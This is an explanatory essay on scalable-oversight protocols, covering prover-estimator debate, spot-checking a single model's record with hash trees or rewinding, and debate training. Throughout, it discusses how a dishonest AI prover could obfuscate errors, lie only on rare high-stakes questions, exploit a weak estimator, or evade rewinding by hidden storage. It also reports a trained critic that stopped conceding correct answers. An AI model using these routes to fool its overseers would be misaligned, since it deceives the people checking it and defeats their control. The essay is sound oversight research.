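A programmer who reviews badly organised code may be sure that it contains a bug without being able to say where. In recursive debate, a challenger in that position has to guess and usually loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the second model, the estimator, instead states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither model can locate the bug, the prover can't do this reliably.

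### The rounds of the debate

The prover gives a yes-or-no answer, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", determines what they imply for the claim.
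3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It also says how the subclaims are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. A trusted random-number generator draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from these probabilities, and the rule turns the draws into a verdict on the current claim.
5. The prover scores the difference between the verdict (1 or 0) and the estimator's earlier probability. The score is positive if the difference is in the direction the prover named and negative if it isn't.
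6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

Suppose the estimator assigned a claim a 30% probability and the prover marks this as too low. The prover gains 0.7 if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.3 if it is "false". If the estimator's new probabilities also imply 30%, the prover's expected gain is zero. If they imply 80%, its expected gain is 0.5. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it is penalized for changing its position between rounds.

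After *d* rounds of splitting, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer replaces the drawn verdict. If the question concerns part of a plan, a fresh copy of the prover supplies that part, as in cross-examination.

Each round's score has ρ times the weight of the previous round's, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the weights are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, then 1 for the human answer. The prover also earns an initial reward of 1/256 if its answer matches one that the random-number generator draws from the estimator's opening probability. When both models are honest and know the answers, this reward is all the prover earns.

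### An error that neither model can find

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims that must all be true for the answer to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither model has any idea which. An honest estimator gives the answer a 0% probability and each subclaim 90%, and reports that exactly one subclaim is false. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, so the verdict is always "false", which matches the 0% estimate, and the prover scores nothing.

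The prover now has to pick a subclaim. If it says 90% is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages zero. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator assigns each new subclaim a probability of 99%, which is nearly always within one percentage point of the truth. In ordinary recursive debate, the same prover would nearly always win.

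If the prover can locate the error and the estimator can't, the prover can gain 0.1 every time by picking one of the nine true subclaims and claiming that 90% is too low. A commenter raised this case in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the protocol. Irving replied that the two models should be the same or similar, and that the estimator should be able to read the prover's reasoning or its context. He accepted that the protocol can fail if the prover is a much stronger model.

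### How much small errors matter

The protocol works best when the main claim doesn't depend on every subclaim being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error of at most ρε in the main claim's probability. This must hold no matter how the estimator relates the subclaims to each other.

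Suppose we conclude that a drug works if more than half of 12 studies support it, and eight do. To overturn the conclusion, at least two of the eight would have to be wrong. An estimator can deny the conclusion by sorting the eight into four pairs and predicting that exactly one pair is wrong, with a 25% probability for each pair. Its probability for each study is then off by only 25 percentage points, but its probability for the conclusion is off by 100.

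No strategy can do better than this. Whenever the conclusion fails, at least two of the eight studies are wrong, so the eight errors add up to at least twice the error in the conclusion. At least one study's error is therefore at least a quarter of the conclusion's error, so ρ = 4.

| Studies in favour, out of 12 | Studies that must be wrong to overturn the claim | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
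| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |

Arguments in which every subclaim must be true are much less stable. If all *q* subclaims are true, the estimator can still assign probability 1 to exactly one being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim's probability is then off by 1/*q*, but the main claim appears certainly false, so ρ is at least *q*. It is exactly *q*, because the probability that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being false.

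Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to study how many parts of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers were wrong. In the drug example, any two supporting studies form one. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight the sensitive blocks can have when the blocks containing any given subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. Four pairs with no studies in common can each have a weight of 1, which gives a total of 4.

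### The mistake in the first version

The first version, from June 2025, used conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones. A marginal probability is the overall chance that a subclaim is true, while a conditional probability is that chance given the answers to other subclaims. The estimator went through the subclaims in order, and each probability depended on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. When the prover picked a subclaim, its conditional probability went into the next round.

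The problem is that the drawn answers can differ from the real ones. In the example with ten subclaims, exactly one is false and nobody knows which. One time in ten, the first nine draws all come out "true", and the estimator must then put the tenth at 0% because exactly one is false. But the tenth subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, so the prover can pick it, say that 0% is too low, and gain 0.9 on average. The prover can therefore profit from a false answer without knowing where the error is, which the protocol was supposed to prevent.

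The corrected version, which added Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors, uses marginal probabilities. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers, and these determine each subclaim's marginal probability. In the example, the tenth subclaim stays at 90% whatever the draws are.

The correction also made stability harder to achieve. The first definition limited the error in every conditional probability, so the estimator's errors were almost independent. If all 12 drug studies support the claim and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 0.05%. Errors could therefore shrink from one level to the next, and the first theorem assumed that they at least halved. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, so the estimator can treat the studies as failing together. Errors of 10 percentage points in each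 study can then cause a 20-point error in the conclusion, and ρ is at least 1 unless the subclaims make no difference.

### Why an honest prover gets its reward

Theorem 6.1 has two halves. For completeness, suppose that all but a fraction γ of questions have a ρ-stable argument, and that on all but a fraction γ the prover can correctly answer every subclaim. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest prover earns an average of at least

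1/ρ^(*d*+1),

whatever the estimator does.

The proof relies on the growing weights. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", ρ is 4, and the estimator first assigns "yes" a probability of 0%. The prover loses the initial 1/256. If the estimator then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, the verdict is "true", the earlier 0% was off by 100 percentage points, and the prover gains 1/64.

The estimator could instead keep giving dishonest estimates and spread the error out. Since each split has ρ = 4, the error can shrink to a quarter of its size in each round, but no further. It falls from 100% to 25%, 6.25% and then about 1.6%. The verdicts match the earlier probabilities until a person answers the last question, so the prover gains nothing before then. It then gains about 1.6% of a point, which is again 1/64. The error shrinks at the same rate as the weights grow, so the prover's gain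 is the same whenever the dishonest estimates stop. Either way, the prover gets four times what it would get with an honest estimator.

In the online discussion, Irving pointed out that mathematicians can re-encode almost any problem so that it has many redundant pieces of evidence, which would make the argument stable. The requirement that the prover can answer every subclaim rules out this trick, because the prover would usually have no feasible way to work out what the evidence shows.

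### Why a dishonest prover gains almost nothing

The other half, soundness, says that for any strategy the prover follows, some estimator keeps its average payoff below

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The margin η can be made as small as desired, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. The estimator is a circuit of size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question and each gate can call the prover. A prover that always answers wrongly earns at most η.

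The estimator's probabilities only have to be indistinguishable from the truth to the prover; they don't have to show which subclaims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this using tests. A test takes a claim, the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, makes a limited number of calls to the prover, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if replacing answers drawn from them with the true answers changes the average result of every such test by less than δ. The prover's score is one of these tests, so if the prover could gain from the estimator's mistakes on average, its strategy would distinguish the estimated answers from the true ones.

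The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent, a method that corrects numbers in many small steps. It starts by making all 2^*q* combinations of answers equally likely. If some test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, the method adjusts them to reduce the difference. The process then repeats with another test. For example, the prover's choices might reveal that subclaims about very small trials are usually false. A test restricted to those subclaims would detect this, and the next adjustment would lower their probabilities. Standard results on online gradient descent imply that about 2^*q*/δ² adjustments are enough.

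No one could run this method, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, so training would have to find it some other way.

The guarantee also assumes that the correct answers to the subclaims, combined by the rule, give the correct answer to the main claim. Another commenter asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, such as finding any claim with a negative tone improbable. People might then accept every subclaim but reject the main claim. An estimator that predicted their answers would give inconsistent estimates between rounds and lose points. Irving agreed that this was a big issue but attributed it to the judge's procedure, which would give wrong answers even if people carried it out in full.

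### What happens to an unstable argument

The soundness half doesn't require stability, because the estimator in the proof works against any split, including one the prover chose because it is fragile. So a false answer earns almost nothing, whether or not the argument for it is stable.

A true answer with an unstable argument may also earn almost nothing. Suppose ten subclaims must all be true at each of three levels, and they all are, but the weights assume ρ = 4. The estimator reports that one subclaim in ten is false at the first level, one in 100 at the second, and one in 1,000 at the third. When a person confirms the last subclaim, the prover gains only 0.001, compared with the 1/256 (about 0.004) it would have earned with an honest estimator. The estimator therefore does better by giving false estimates, and training would do little to encourage the prover to give true answers to such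 questions. In this sense, instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

Beth Barnes, who led the earlier trials with human debaters, was impressed by the formal work but said it shouldn't change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because it still can't distinguish an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Irving agreed. Barnes hopes for a protocol that accepts long, fragile arguments when the models could have found an error if there were one, as with a mathematical proof whose lemmas they understand.

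The 2025 version proposed making fragile arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety would then have depended on the evidence being independent, and asking people more questions of the same kind can't establish that. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested testing models on whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

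Under the corrected definition, such votes don't produce stability anyway. Suppose the main claim requires ten other claims to be true, and 11 unanimous reports support each of the ten. The estimator's probabilities can imply that six of the reports behind one claim are wrong, without identifying the claim or the reports. Each report then has a 6/110 chance of being wrong, while the main claim appears certainly false, so ρ rises from 10 before the votes to 110/6, or about 18. Extra evidence lowers ρ only where the conclusion rests on a majority, as in the drug example.

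### What the guarantee costs

With ρ = 4, ten subclaims per claim and three rounds, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/4⁴, or 1/256. This is small compared with the final-round score, which can reach 1, but much better than what random challenges achieve against a single hidden error among 1,000 claims.

The bound on the estimator's size is much less encouraging. For *q* = 10, the factor 2^(3*q*) is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The margin η also has to be well below the reward of 1/256, or a lying prover could earn as much as an honest one. If η is 1% of that reward, 1/η² adds a factor of about 655 million. The full bound is about 6 × 10¹⁹ times the length of the question, before any hidden constants. Checking all 1,000 claims at the bottom of the argument would take far less computing power. A trained estimator may need much less than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee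 this.

A long argument doesn't necessarily make up for the large constant. Each extra level multiplies the size of the full argument by *q* and divides the reward by ρ. Keeping η in proportion to the reward multiplies the bound by ρ². For ρ = 4 and *q* = 10, each level makes the argument ten times larger and the bound sixteen times larger, so the bound never falls below the size of the argument. A guaranteed saving requires *q* to be greater than ρ², which means at least 17 subclaims when ρ is 4. The factor 2^(3*q*) is then more than two quadrillion.

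The most obvious way to split a trace also saves nothing. Halving a trace of *T* steps until single steps remain takes log₂ *T* rounds, as in the halving protocol. A stretch is correct only if both of its halves are, so each split is an AND of two subclaims and has ρ = 2. The guaranteed reward is

1/2^(log₂ *T* + 1) = 1/(2*T*).

For a trace of about a million steps, this is one part in two million. The estimator's probabilities give no stronger a signal than a challenger that picks steps at random, which would find a single error about once in a million debates. Splitting into tenths instead of halves shrinks the reward further, to 1/(10*T*). The protocol can therefore help with conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence, but not with a calculation or proof in which every step must be right.

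### Honest on average, with the prover moving first

The soundness guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. Theorem 6.2 uses it to bound the prover's error rate once training has converged. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions and the margins are small enough, the prover gives wrong answers to less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. For ε = 1%, more than 95% of its answers are correct.

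The theorem does not restrict which questions make up the rest. Suppose a prover lies only on the one question in 1,000 where a false answer would do the most damage. Even if it loses the full reward of 1/256 for every lie, its average payoff falls by only 1/256,000. Training would have to be extremely precise to remove this behavior. For ε = 1%, Theorem 6.2 assumes that both models are within 1/25,600 of their best possible payoff. The outcome of a single debate is also weak evidence about the question debated, because the payoff depends partly on chance.

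The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, a concept from game theory. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, knowing that the other, the follower, will see it and pick the best response. Here, the prover leads. An honest prover can commit safely because its reward is guaranteed against every estimator. But the proof constructs the estimator by using a particular prover against itself, so the prover has to be fixed first.

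An estimator that works well for the current prover may work badly after the prover changes. If the prover starts using a new kind of misleading argument, the estimator has to learn new probabilities, and until it does, the prover may be rewarded for lying. Training would have to let the estimator catch up after each change in the prover. In Guan and Hou's small experiment, the estimator never had to catch up because the prover barely changed.

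### Sampling a subclaim instead

Li and colleagues removed both limitations by returning to a challenger that picks the subclaim. Their protocol handles the same stable problems. The prover splits its claim and states which subclaims are true. The challenger calculates ρ for this split, and the prover loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim.

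The challenger gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total, and it keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. The smallest possible sum is ρ. The challenger then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

Suppose a drug should be approved only if it passes a safety trial and more than half of 12 studies show that it works. The prover says that it passed and that eight studies support it. The safety trial gets a weight of 1, because an error there alone would reverse the conclusion. Each of the eight studies gets a weight of 1/2, because at least two would have to be wrong to reverse it. The total is 5, so the challenger picks the safety trial one time in five and each supporting study one time in ten. If the drug should not be approved, the challenger picks a false subclaim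 at least one time in five.

The challenger has to work out how the argument fits together, but it doesn't have to identify which subclaim is false. Over *d* rounds, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that probability is at least 1/64, so 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of catching the false answer at least once. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each model's honest strategy works regardless of what the other model does.

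In the theory, an honest prover wins every one of these debates, but it won't with real people as judges. If people answer the final question wrongly 1% of the time, an honest prover will lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. Developers could allow a few losses, but a false answer may lose only 1.6% of debates, and distinguishing that from 1% takes thousands of debates. The protocol then needs more human answers than the 1,000 needed to check every claim at the bottom.

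Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box, provided that every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. Whatever questions a checker tends to ask, some set of errors exists that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker rarely finds. A checker that asks *m* questions has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of noticing those errors. In the example with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, any checker needs at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time, even with an honest challenger's help.

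This limit explains why prover-estimator debate couldn't reduce the number of questions on a trace split into halves. There, ρ^*d* equals *T*, so any method that uses only the split and human answers has to ask a number of questions proportional to the length of the trace. The pointing protocol needs only one question because the challenger has rerun the whole procedure. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the second model's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or some known structure in human judgements.

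## Checking a single model without an opponent

Every protocol so far uses a second model to challenge the prover or estimate its claims. If both models are dishonest, or both miss the same error, the judge can accept a false answer. A judge who could check one model alone would avoid this problem. Theorists have long known how to do this for ordinary computations, but their best-known methods fail when a computation depends on human judgement.

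### How one prover can convince a judge

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a judge questions a single untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects its claim. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can use one to settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that the 2018 debate game covers. The basic idea is to turn logic into algebra and test the algebra at random points.

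Take the statement "*x* or *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that the statement is true for three of the four combinations. The polynomial *p*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so the judge can proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up *p* over both values of *y* and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = *x* + 1.
2. The judge checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 3, then picks a random number for *x*, say 17. The prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(17) = 18.
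3. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = *p*(17, *y*) = 17 − 16*y*.
4. The judge checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 18, picks a random number for *y*, say 5, and checks that *h*(5) and *p*(17, 5) are both −63.

A prover that falsely claims all four combinations work has to send a different *g*, such as 2*x* + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random *x* (here, 35 instead of 18). The prover then has to defend that value, and the judge very probably catches the lie at the last step. With 100 variables, the judge needs 100 rounds instead of having to check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

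### Why this fails with human judgement

The last step requires the value of *p* at *x* = 17 and *y* = 5. If *p* is a formula, this is simple arithmetic. But suppose *p* is a person's verdict on whether a caffeine study is sound, where *x* = 1 means the trial was randomised and *y* = 1 means few people dropped out. A person can judge the four real kinds of study, but nobody can judge one where *x* is 17. The judge could calculate a value from the four real verdicts, but if each study were described by 100 yes-or-no facts, the calculation would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts.

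A theorem relativises if it stays true no matter which shared oracle everyone involved can consult. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativise, and neither does the PCP theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as letting a judge check a specially encoded solution by reading only three random bits. The 2018 debate theorem relativises because the two models only choose real values and the judge only receives questions a person could answer.

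In June 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall argued that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask people questions, but we have no circuit diagram of human judgement to convert into algebra. This is a rule of thumb, and a method that uses some known structure in human judgement could be an exception.

### When every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover method can work with every oracle. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For any reasonable time limit *t*, some problem that takes *t* steps to solve requires the judge to ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, however long the judge and prover talk.

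Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs "yes" if an even number of the replies are "yes". Changing any one reply reverses the verdict. The true verdict is "no", and the judge can ask only 100 of the questions. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends its reply was the opposite, and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would if that were the real reply. Unless the judge asks that question, the conversation looks exactly like an honest proof of "yes". The judge asks it at most 10% of the time, so a judge who reliably accepts honest proofs will accept this lie about 90% of the time.

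The lie takes hardly any more computing power than an honest proof, so assuming that the prover has limited power doesn't rule it out. An honest challenger helps because it can identify which reply the prover changed, and the judge can then settle the matter with one question.

Barbara and colleagues also proved a limit for claims that rest on a witness, such as a plan. In general, the prover has to send text proportional in length to the witness, even if the judge can ask far more questions than the procedure uses.

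### Spot-checking a procedure that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by requiring the procedure to be ε-robust, meaning that changing at most a fraction ε of the answers to its queries never changes its verdict. For example, if 667 of 1,001 people vote "yes", it takes 167 changed votes to reverse the majority. That result therefore stays the same with errors in up to 16% of the votes, whereas a single wrong answer reverses the verdict of the even-or-odd procedure.

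When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition counts only the changed answers as errors. If the prover wrongly calls a caffeine study sound, that is one error, and truthful answers to follow-up questions about the study still count as correct.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet the requirement.

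Suppose a procedure asks 100,000 questions and is robust to ε = 1%. Any record that leads to a false verdict must then contain more than 1,000 false answers. The judge checks 2/ε = 200 entries at random, and the chance of missing every false answer is at most

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

With 459 checks, the risk falls to 1%. At two minutes each, those checks take about 15 hours, while checking the whole record would take more than 3,300 hours. The number of checks depends only on ε and the acceptable risk, so it would be the same for 100 million questions.

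### Making the model commit to its answers

Spot checks are useless if the model can fill in the record after it learns which entries the judge will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a hash tree. The model computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each question together with its answer. It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. For 100,000 entries, this takes 17 levels.

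The protocol then has four steps:

1. The model runs the procedure, records every question and answer, and sends the judge the root.
2. The model proves that it has a record matching the root, and that the procedure would ask these questions and output "yes" if the recorded answers were correct.
3. The judge picks random entries. The model reveals each one, along with the 17 fingerprints needed to recompute the root from it.
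4. People answer the chosen questions. The judge rejects if any of their answers differs from the record.

Step 2 takes the recorded answers as given, so it involves only ordinary computation. Joe Kilian's 1992 method for short proofs therefore works here, though it wouldn't work for the original procedure. Without this step, a model could record 100,000 true answers and attach a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

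The rule in step 4 can reject an honest model that predicts human answers imperfectly. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, it passes 200 checks only 13% of the time, even though those errors may not change the verdict. Allowing some mismatches would help. For example, if an honest model errs on 0.1% of questions and the procedure is robust to a 1% error rate, the judge could check 1,500 entries and reject if more than six are wrong. An honest model would then pass more than 99.9% of the time, and a false record would fail more than 99% of the time.

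The protocol also assumes that each question has one fixed answer. If people split three to one on a question, another person's answer may contradict an honest record. The procedure could define the answer as the majority view of a 101-person panel, but each spot check would then take 101 human answers.

### Rewinding the model instead

The hash tree provides computational soundness, which means the guarantee holds only against provers with realistic computing power. A prover that could find two records with the same fingerprint could switch between them. Statistical soundness is stronger and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

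Chen and colleagues also give protocols with statistical soundness, but these require more work from the judge. The judge's computing time grows with the size and depth of the procedure. The number of human answers grows with the number of levels of questions, where each level can depend on answers from earlier levels.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether oversight should rely on cryptography while AI is advancing so fast. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If correct, the results also imply a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither the refutation nor the faster attack targets hash functions, but a method for supervising very capable models shouldn't depend on those models being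 unable to break cryptography if there is an alternative.

An alternative is to save the model's state just after it computes the record. The judge asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier requests, so its answers can't depend on them. Separate copies serve the same purpose in cross-examination. The protocol has statistical soundness and still needs only about 1/ε human answers, up to logarithmic factors. However, the guarantee fails if the model can store information where the judge doesn't reset it.

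Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Their largest procedure called the classifier 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times. Across procedures of different sizes, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

For that level of risk, 76 checks are enough only if ε is about 30%. At ε = 1%, the judge would need nearly 2,800. The test shows that the protocol runs and scales, but the procedures tested were built to be robust. After a one-time set-up, checking took less computing time than running the procedure directly only above about seven million queries.

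### When a single query is enough

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs no robustness and only one query, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the oracle squares numbers, so O(*x*) = *x*², and the procedure asks about 2 and then 5. The model finds a polynomial that gives the questions in order, *G*(*z*) = 3*z* − 1, since *G*(1) = 2 and *G*(2) = 5. The matching polynomial for the answers is

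*F*(*z*) = O(*G*(*z*)) = 9*z*² − 6*z* + 1,

which gives 4 and 25. The model commits to both polynomials and proves that the verdict follows from these questions and answers.

The judge then picks a random *z*, say 10. The model gives *G*(10) = 29 and *F*(10) = 841, and the judge queries the oracle for O(29), which is also 841. To pass off 24 as the second answer, a model would need a different *F*, such as 9*z*² − 7*z* + 2. That gives 832 at *z* = 10, so the judge rejects.

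One random point is enough because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, they agree at most at a billion points. If the judge chooses from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the chance of hitting one of those points is at most about 3 in 10³⁰. The model's commitment still relies on cryptography.

A database can be converted into a suitable polynomial, but no one knows how to do this for human judgement. The judge would again have to ask people about points that don't correspond to real questions. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

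### Answers that carry a signature

Having the oracle sign its answers also avoids the impossibility result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this works for any procedure under a standard cryptographic assumption. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model proves that it has a complete record in which every answer carries a valid signature, so the judge doesn't have to repeat any questions.

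This also keeps the record private. For example, an employer could verify that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records or the doctor's answers. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, without signatures, neither single-prover methods nor debate can provide this kind of privacy in general.

Signatures work well for databases and laboratory tests, but they don't reduce the amount of human judgement needed. A person has to answer and sign every question in the trace, so the model can't substitute its own predictions for that person's answers.

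### Comparison with debate

For procedures that depend on unsigned human answers, the practical choice is between a challenger and spot checks.

| | Debate with a full trace | One model with spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-judgement queries | At most 1 with fixed answers; about K² human answers if people vary | About 1/ε |
| Condition on the procedure | None with fixed answers; low K if people vary | The verdict survives a fraction ε of wrong answers |
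| Assumption about the models | At least one is honest and can carry out the procedure | The model can't break the hash function, or the judge can rewind it |

Robustness to wrong answers is a separate requirement from a low sensitivity constant K, which limits the effect of small shifts in all the answers. In the chain of 10,000 steps with 101 people voting at each, the record holds about a million votes. If only ten people approve of a bad step, 41 false approvals are enough to pass it. The procedure is therefore robust only if no more than about 0.004% of the answers are wrong, and 2/ε comes to about 50,000 checks. The stochastic debate protocol could settle a dispute over such a chain with about 1,060 human answers.

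Majority votes at each step therefore help debate much more than they help spot checks. To make a procedure robust, designers have to spread the support for its verdict across enough answers that no small group of them can reverse it. This might be possible for a review that pools hundreds of studies, but not for a contract that one bad clause can ruin.

### Whether the debaters must be equally able

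Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able models doesn't apply to doubly-efficient debate. Its definition requires the honest model to win in a fixed, polynomial amount of time against an opponent with unlimited time. Even a dishonest prover with a million times the challenger's computing power has to write a trace, and a false answer requires a false entry in it. The challenger finds that entry by carrying out the procedure once.

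The honest model must still be able to carry out the procedure and predict human answers. Protocols without a full trace, such as prover-estimator debate, can require the two models to be closer in ability.

The objection that one of the models has to be honest is harder to answer. Doubly-efficient debate has no guarantees when both models are dishonest. Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any model. A dishonest challenger could let a false answer through by staying silent. With spot checks on a robust procedure, the judge would probably reject that answer without another model's help.

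## Training the models and deciding whether to trust them

Since debate needs at least one honest model, training has to produce one.

### The training loop

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the prover and the challenger by self-play, the method that made Go programs better than any human player. On the contract task, the prover drafts a contract with its trace, and the challenger accepts the trace or disputes a step. Software can check a disputed calculation, so a person rules only on human-judgement queries. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one. The training algorithm makes each model more likely to repeat the moves that earned points.

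The models start with what they learned about people from ordinary text, and they learn more from the rulings. For 10,000 contracts, people have to give at most 10,000 answers. At two minutes each, that would take about 42 eight-hour days, while a lawyer would need 20,000 working days to read every contract.

This assumes that one answer settles a dispute. If people disagree and the judge asks a panel of 1,060, each dispute takes about 35 hours of human work, more than twice the two days a lawyer needs to read the contract. But training can use much noisier rulings, because random errors average out over many debates. Prover-estimator debate uses this by scoring the estimator's last probability against a single human answer.

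### Using the trained models

After training, the models still hold a debate about each answer, but no person takes part. The prover's answer stands unless the challenger objects.

The basic game doesn't prepare a challenger well for this role. The challenger loses if it accepts a trace and also if it disputes a correct step, so objecting every time never leaves it worse off. If it always objects, its objections carry no information unless someone rules on them. One remedy would be to transfer a small part of the challenger's score to the prover for each failed objection. If a successful objection earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1/9 of a point, objecting raises the challenger's expected score only when it estimates more than a 10% chance that the step is wrong.

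This problem has already appeared in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

Google DeepMind's approach avoids the problem by discarding the critic after training. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the solver's initial answer, because the debate's purpose is to make that answer correct. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and they don't mind if it lies as long as the solver learns to answer correctly. Discarding the critic saves computing power, but it leaves no check on individual answers when the solver is given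 a kind of task it didn't see in training.

### A winning strategy that training may not find

The theorems prove that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. A very short program that prints the factors of RSA-2048 also exists, but knowing that doesn't help anyone find it. Honest play in debate is easier to find because developers can describe it as following the judge's procedure and reporting the results. Still, the models have to learn to do this accurately over thousands of steps.

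Training usually stops improving when small changes to either model no longer help, though larger changes may lead to much better strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* offers only weak evidence that training would reach them. Efficient algorithms can solve leader-follower games if every strategy can be listed in a table, which is impossible for a language model. Step-by-step arguments for knowledge that a model has picked up from many examples might also have to be very large.

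Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers using prover-estimator debate can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff. This works only if the estimator is playing close to its best, since a prover can also earn a high payoff by exploiting a poor estimator. The payoff also changes very little with the prover's error rate. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, a prover that answers 5% of questions wrongly earns about 1/5,120 less per debate than one that makes no mistakes. If chance typically moves each debate's payoff by 0.3, developers would need about nine million debates to detect that difference with 95% confidence.

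Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give three pieces of practical advice based on the protocol.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two models different roles. One proposes a solution and defends it with evidence, while the other looks for flaws and assesses the evidence. In many earlier experiments, the two debaters differed only in who spoke first. Separate roles also suit open-ended tasks, which don't come with two ready-made answers to defend.

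Developers can get explicit probabilities from a model by sampling its answer several times or by reading off the probability it assigns to the word "true". Both models could go through an argument step by step and give a probability for each claim. The steps where their probabilities differ most would be natural ones to dispute.

**The challenger should get several updates for each update to the prover**, so that it can catch up whenever the prover changes its arguments. Kenton and colleagues instead used one model for both roles and divided each batch about equally between the two.

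### Trials with judges weaker than the debaters

Most experiments have measured whether debates help a judge but have not trained the debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less consistent benefits when the debaters had no private information. Debates about a hidden text may help mainly because the debaters quote from it. If so, these benefits are little evidence that a judge can check a difficult argument.

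*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points without anyone telling the models which answers were correct. Training a single model to persuade the judge, a set-up called consultancy, produced no such gain.

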